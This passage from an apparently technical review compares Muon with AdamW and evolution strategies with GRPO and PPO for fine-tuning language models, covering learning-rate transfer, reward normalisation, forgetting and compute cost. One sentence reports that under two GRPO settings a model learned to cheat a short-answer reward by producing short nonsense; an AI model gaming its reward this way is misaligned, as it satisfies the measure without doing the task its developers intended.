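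Muon was harder to tune than AdamW. Its best learning rate was about a third of AdamW's, and its loss rose quickly above that rate, while AdamW's loss stayed flat across its range. A developer who reused AdamW's rate for Muon would have been in the region where loss rises quickly. This is a little surprising, since the rescaling is supposed to let both optimisers use the same rate. One possible reason is that AdamW's steps are usually smaller than $\eta$ because recent gradients partly cancel, whereas Muon restores its update to full size every time. The factor of three isn't a safe conversion rule, because Zhao and colleagues found that Muon needed a higher rate than AdamW in GRPO.

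Muon also brings settings of its own. It applies only to matrices inside the model, so Adam still trains the embeddings, the output layer and the normalisation weights. When a large model's matrices are split across several GPUs, the software processes each piece separately by default. Four pieces that each stretch a vector by at most a factor of one can together stretch it by a factor of two. The same learning rate could therefore give larger updates on a large, divided model than on a small one that fits on a single GPU. The comparison covered only one model size, so it can't show whether Muon's learning rate carries over between sizes. It also didn't include adapters.

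### How evolution strategies train a model

Evolution strategies (ES) need no gradients. Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2026), in *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, applied them to all the weights of models with billions of weights. Each step starts with $N$ copies of the current model. The program adds random noise $\sigma\varepsilon_i$ to copy $i$, where every entry of $\varepsilon_i$ comes from a bell curve with standard deviation one. Each copy answers the training prompts, always choosing its most likely token, and receives an average reward $R_i$. The update is

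$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t + \frac{\eta}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} Z_i\,\varepsilon_i, \qquad Z_i = \frac{R_i-\text{mean}(R)}{\text{std}(R)}.$$

If three copies score 0.30, 0.34 and 0.38, their values of $Z$ are −1.22, 0 and +1.22. The model moves towards the third copy's noise and away from the first copy's.

The main settings are the population $N$, the noise scale $\sigma$ and the learning rate $\eta$. Qiu and colleagues, who write the learning rate as $\alpha$, used $N = 30$, $\sigma = 0.001$ and $\eta = 0.0005$. Earlier work had used populations of 10,000 or more on networks with at most a few million weights. To save memory, the program stores only the random seed for each copy and regenerates the noise when needed.

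### One setting for seven models

The main test was Countdown, a puzzle in which the model must combine given numbers with basic arithmetic to reach a target. Qiu and colleagues trained on 200 problems for 500 steps and tested on 2,000 others, using the same ES settings for every model. They compared ES with three RL methods that could use the same total number of answers: GRPO, a variant called Dr. GRPO, and PPO, an older method that also trains a second model to predict rewards. The table gives the percentage of test problems solved.

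| Model | Untrained | PPO, tuned | GRPO, tuned | Best RL at library defaults | ES |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 0.5B | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 13.5 | 14.4 |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5B | 0.7 | 14.2 | 14.8 | 31.0 | 37.3 |
| Qwen2.5, 3B | 10.0 | 20.1 | 32.5 | 43.8 | 60.5 |
| Qwen2.5, 7B | 31.2 | 55.1 | 54.2 | 57.5 | 66.8 |
| Llama 3.2, 1B | 0.4 | 11.2 | 14.5 | 14.9 | 16.8 |
| Llama 3.2, 3B | 3.2 | 35.3 | 39.4 | 47.8 | 51.6 |
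| Llama 3.1, 8B | 8.1 | 42.8 | 51.3 | 50.2 | 61.2 |

ES beat the best RL result on every model, by 0.9 to 16.7 points. However, the researchers tuned RL only lightly, trying two learning rates, $10^{-6}$ and $10^{-5}$, and two strengths of KL penalty for each model. The RL runs at library defaults, which used a learning rate of $10^{-6}$ for every model, beat the tuned runs on six of the seven models. The results therefore show that ES can work without retuning, but they don't show that RL needs retuning.

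On other tasks the evidence is more mixed. ES raised the score of a 14-billion-weight Qwen2.5 model from 0.2% to 29.5% on the ARC-AGI puzzles, and that of a 3-billion-weight one from 2.5% to 69.5% on Sudoku, but ES was not compared with RL in either test. On the MATH500 maths benchmark, three ES checkpoints scored 76.6% to 80.6%, about the same as published RL models, which scored 78.0% to 80.6%.

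In another experiment, Qiu and colleagues trained the 7-billion-weight Qwen2.5 to give short answers, repeating each setting four times. The rewards varied about fifteen times as much between GRPO runs as between ES runs. Under two GRPO settings, the model also learned to cheat by producing short nonsense. The experiment used only two training prompts and eight test prompts, so it is weak evidence about ordinary fine-tuning.

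### What reward normalisation removes

Subtracting the mean reward and dividing by the standard deviation makes the update independent of the reward's units. A reward from 0 to 1 and the same reward multiplied by 2,000 give identical values of $Z$, so the learning rate needn't change with the scale of the task's scores. Adam similarly makes updates largely independent of the gradients' scale.

Subtracting the mean reward also removes a penalty that all the copies share. *The Evolution Strategies Paradox* (Dailey, Schweighofer and colleagues, 2026) reports that every noisy copy can score worse than the current model for much of a run, even while the model keeps improving. With billions of weights, all the random changes have almost the same length, so curvature lowers each copy's reward by about the same amount. The remaining differences in reward show which directions were less harmful.

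At Qiu and colleagues' settings, averaging over 30 copies of the model gives an update about an eleventh as long as the random change made to a single copy. Near a smooth peak, the harm from curvature grows with the square of the distance moved, so the update causes about 120 times less of it than a single random change does. Neither ratio depends on the number of weights, which may help explain why the settings carry over to larger models.

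With normalisation, a trivial difference between the copies' scores produces as large an update as an important one, whereas the update would otherwise shrink when the copies score almost alike. Cho and Han (2026), in *Reward-Aware Population Scaling of Evolutionary Strategies in LLM Fine-Tuning*, tested an extreme case with two pairs of copies, each pair using the same noise with opposite signs. This leaves two numbers to normalise, and the result is always the same apart from sign, however small the gap between them.

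They trained Qwen2.5 models of 0.5, 1.5 and 7 billion weights on GSM8K and on TREC, a question-sorting task. Training collapsed in all six cases with normalised rewards and in none with raw rewards. With raw rewards, accuracy rose in every case except the smallest model on GSM8K. Removing normalisation makes a tiny population workable, but the learning rate then depends on the reward's scale again.

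Smaller models can need larger populations, which favours tuning the population on a small model. *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports that, on GSM8K, the 0.5-billion-weight Qwen2.5 got worse later in training with populations of 8 and 16 but kept improving with 32 and 64. For the 1.5- and 3-billion-weight models, populations of 16, 32 and 64 gave much more similar results, so a population large enough for the smallest model would also have worked for the other two.

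### Why width should matter less

Random noise should disturb a wide layer less than an aligned gradient step does, because the earlier argument about sums gives an output change of about $\sigma\sqrt n$ for noise and $\eta n$ for aligned steps. This is an inference that the ES studies don't test directly.

The 0.5-billion-weight version of Qwen2.5 has a width of 896, and the 7-billion-weight version has a width of 3,584. For inputs of size one, adding noise of 0.001 to each weight changes a typical output by 0.03 in the smaller model and 0.06 in the larger. The effect of the noise doubles, whereas the effect of an aligned step would quadruple. Increasing the width to 8,192 would multiply the effect of the noise by only another 1.5, if depth and the sensitivity of the checkpoint made no difference.

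The useful part of the update grows even less. For a reward that changes linearly with the weights, Dailey and colleagues split the update into a part along the gradient and a part at right angles to it. With $d$ weights, their typical lengths are

$$\eta \qquad\text{and}\qquad \eta\sqrt{\frac{d-1}{N}}.$$

The first doesn't depend on model size. The second is noise, and for a 7-billion-weight model with 30 copies, it is more than 15,000 times longer than the first. Training can work despite this noise only if changing the weights in most directions barely affects the model.

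*Hyper-ES* (2026) argues that the same imbalance makes direct ES "ineffective and unstable" for large language models. It proposes searching a much smaller space that contains directions relevant to the task. The Countdown results contradict the claim that direct ES is ineffective, at least on that task. The claim that it is unstable has more support, because the noise accumulates.

The fixed noise scale also has limits. On Sudoku, Dailey and colleagues found that training with $\sigma$ at 0.0001 or 0.00025 made much less progress than at 0.001, even though more of the copies beat the current model. They used 0.04 for a small image classifier trained from scratch. *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale* (2025), which uses low-rank noise that needs less computation, searched for settings separately in each of its small-network RL environments. One value may suit pretrained language models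 of ordinary widths without suiting all models. The widths of the Countdown models vary less than fivefold. The square-root argument predicts only a twofold change over that range, so a weak dependence on width could easily have gone unnoticed.

### Stronger GRPO baselines

In *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs*, Abdi, Gupta and colleagues (2026) repeated the comparison on two small models and four tasks, and GRPO did better in seven of the eight cases. They used one group of settings for all the ES runs and another for all the GRPO runs, so neither method was tuned separately for each model. The table shows their Countdown results beside those of Qiu and colleagues.

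| Model | Qiu: ES | Qiu: best GRPO variant | Abdi: ES | Abdi: GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 1.5B | 37.3 | 31.0 | 53.0 | 56.4 |
| Llama 3.2, 1B | 16.8 | 14.9 | 15.2 | 37.6 |

On Llama, the two groups' ES results nearly agree, but Abdi and colleagues' GRPO result is two and a half times as high as the original study's. This suggests that the original study's RL baseline was weak. The Qwen results are harder to compare because ES also did much better in Abdi and colleagues' study, which reports each run's peak accuracy.

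*Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry* (Hoy, Wang and Pan, 2026) found ES more competitive. The researchers trained a 4-billion-weight Qwen3 on four tasks and chose both methods' settings from small sweeps. The table gives accuracy after training on each task alone.

| Task | Untrained | GRPO | ES, 100 steps | ES, 300 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown | 20.5 | 74.5 | 75.1 | 78.6 |
| Maths | 61.8 | 68.8 | 72.4 | 74.0 |
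| Chemistry | 63.4 | 74.9 | 68.1 | 76.5 |
| Yes-or-no reading questions | 83.7 | 86.6 | 87.2 | 88.1 |

Their ES sweep tested only three settings, with $\eta$ always half of $\sigma$. The highest, $\sigma = 0.0015$, worked best, so the true optimum may be higher. But 0.0015 is close to Qiu and colleagues' value, which is modest support for reusing that value on a new model family.

### Forgetting and the number of steps

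Even if the noise scale and learning rate carry over, the developer still has to decide when to stop. In Abdi and colleagues' Countdown run on Qwen2.5, ES stopped improving after about 200 steps, but its accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of everyday reasoning, kept falling, to about 10% below its best. GRPO's HellaSwag accuracy stayed stable.

Hoy and colleagues explain the drift as a random walk. In directions that don't affect the reward, the updates are pure noise, and after $T$ steps the expected squared distance from the start is

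$$\frac{\eta^2\,T\,d}{N}.$$

The formula has no fitted constants, yet the measured drift over 500 steps grew at 96% of the predicted rate for the Qwen3 model and 102% for a 3-billion-parameter Llama model. After 100 steps on Countdown, the Qwen3 weights had moved 87 times as far under ES as under GRPO. The distance under ES doubles when the number of steps quadruples and halves when the population quadruples.

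Most of this movement is harmless to the task being trained, but it can hurt performance on other tasks. Hoy and colleagues trained the models on the four tasks in turn, using 100 ES steps for each because 300 had damaged performance on earlier tasks. Over the four stages, the Qwen3 model's MMLU score fell from 77.5% to 73.8% under ES and rose to 78.3% under GRPO. But its instruction-following score rose 2.2 points under ES and fell 1.3 under GRPO.

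The choice of 100 steps didn't carry over well. Averaged over three seeds, the Qwen3 model's Countdown accuracy fell from 74.5% just after that stage to 64.9% after the other three stages. On the 3-billion-weight Llama, with one seed, it fell from 37.4% to 20.3%. Both models kept their Countdown accuracy when trained with GRPO. A developer who needs to preserve other abilities would therefore need to tune the number of steps for each model and test it on more than the new task.

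### The cost of avoiding a sweep

ES uses its computation to generate answers. In Hoy and colleagues' runs, 30 copies of the model each answered 200 prompts at every ES step, so 100 steps produced 600,000 answers, compared with about 40,000 for GRPO. They estimate that ES used only 3.7 times as much computation as GRPO for 100 steps, because it skips the gradient calculation, and 11 times as much for 300 steps. The ratio of running times could differ from these estimates, because generating text uses hardware less efficiently than training on it.

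By that estimate, one untuned ES run of 100 steps takes about as much computation as a GRPO sweep of four learning rates. ES would save computation only if GRPO needed a larger search than that, or if the ES settings worked the first time. On very large models, ES also has the advantage of needing little more memory than running the model does, and the machines exchange only random seeds and rewards. But Qiu and colleagues' largest ES run was on a model of 14 billion weights, and they compared ES with RL only on models of up to 8 billion. Both sizes are well below those at which a sweep takes too much computation to be practical.
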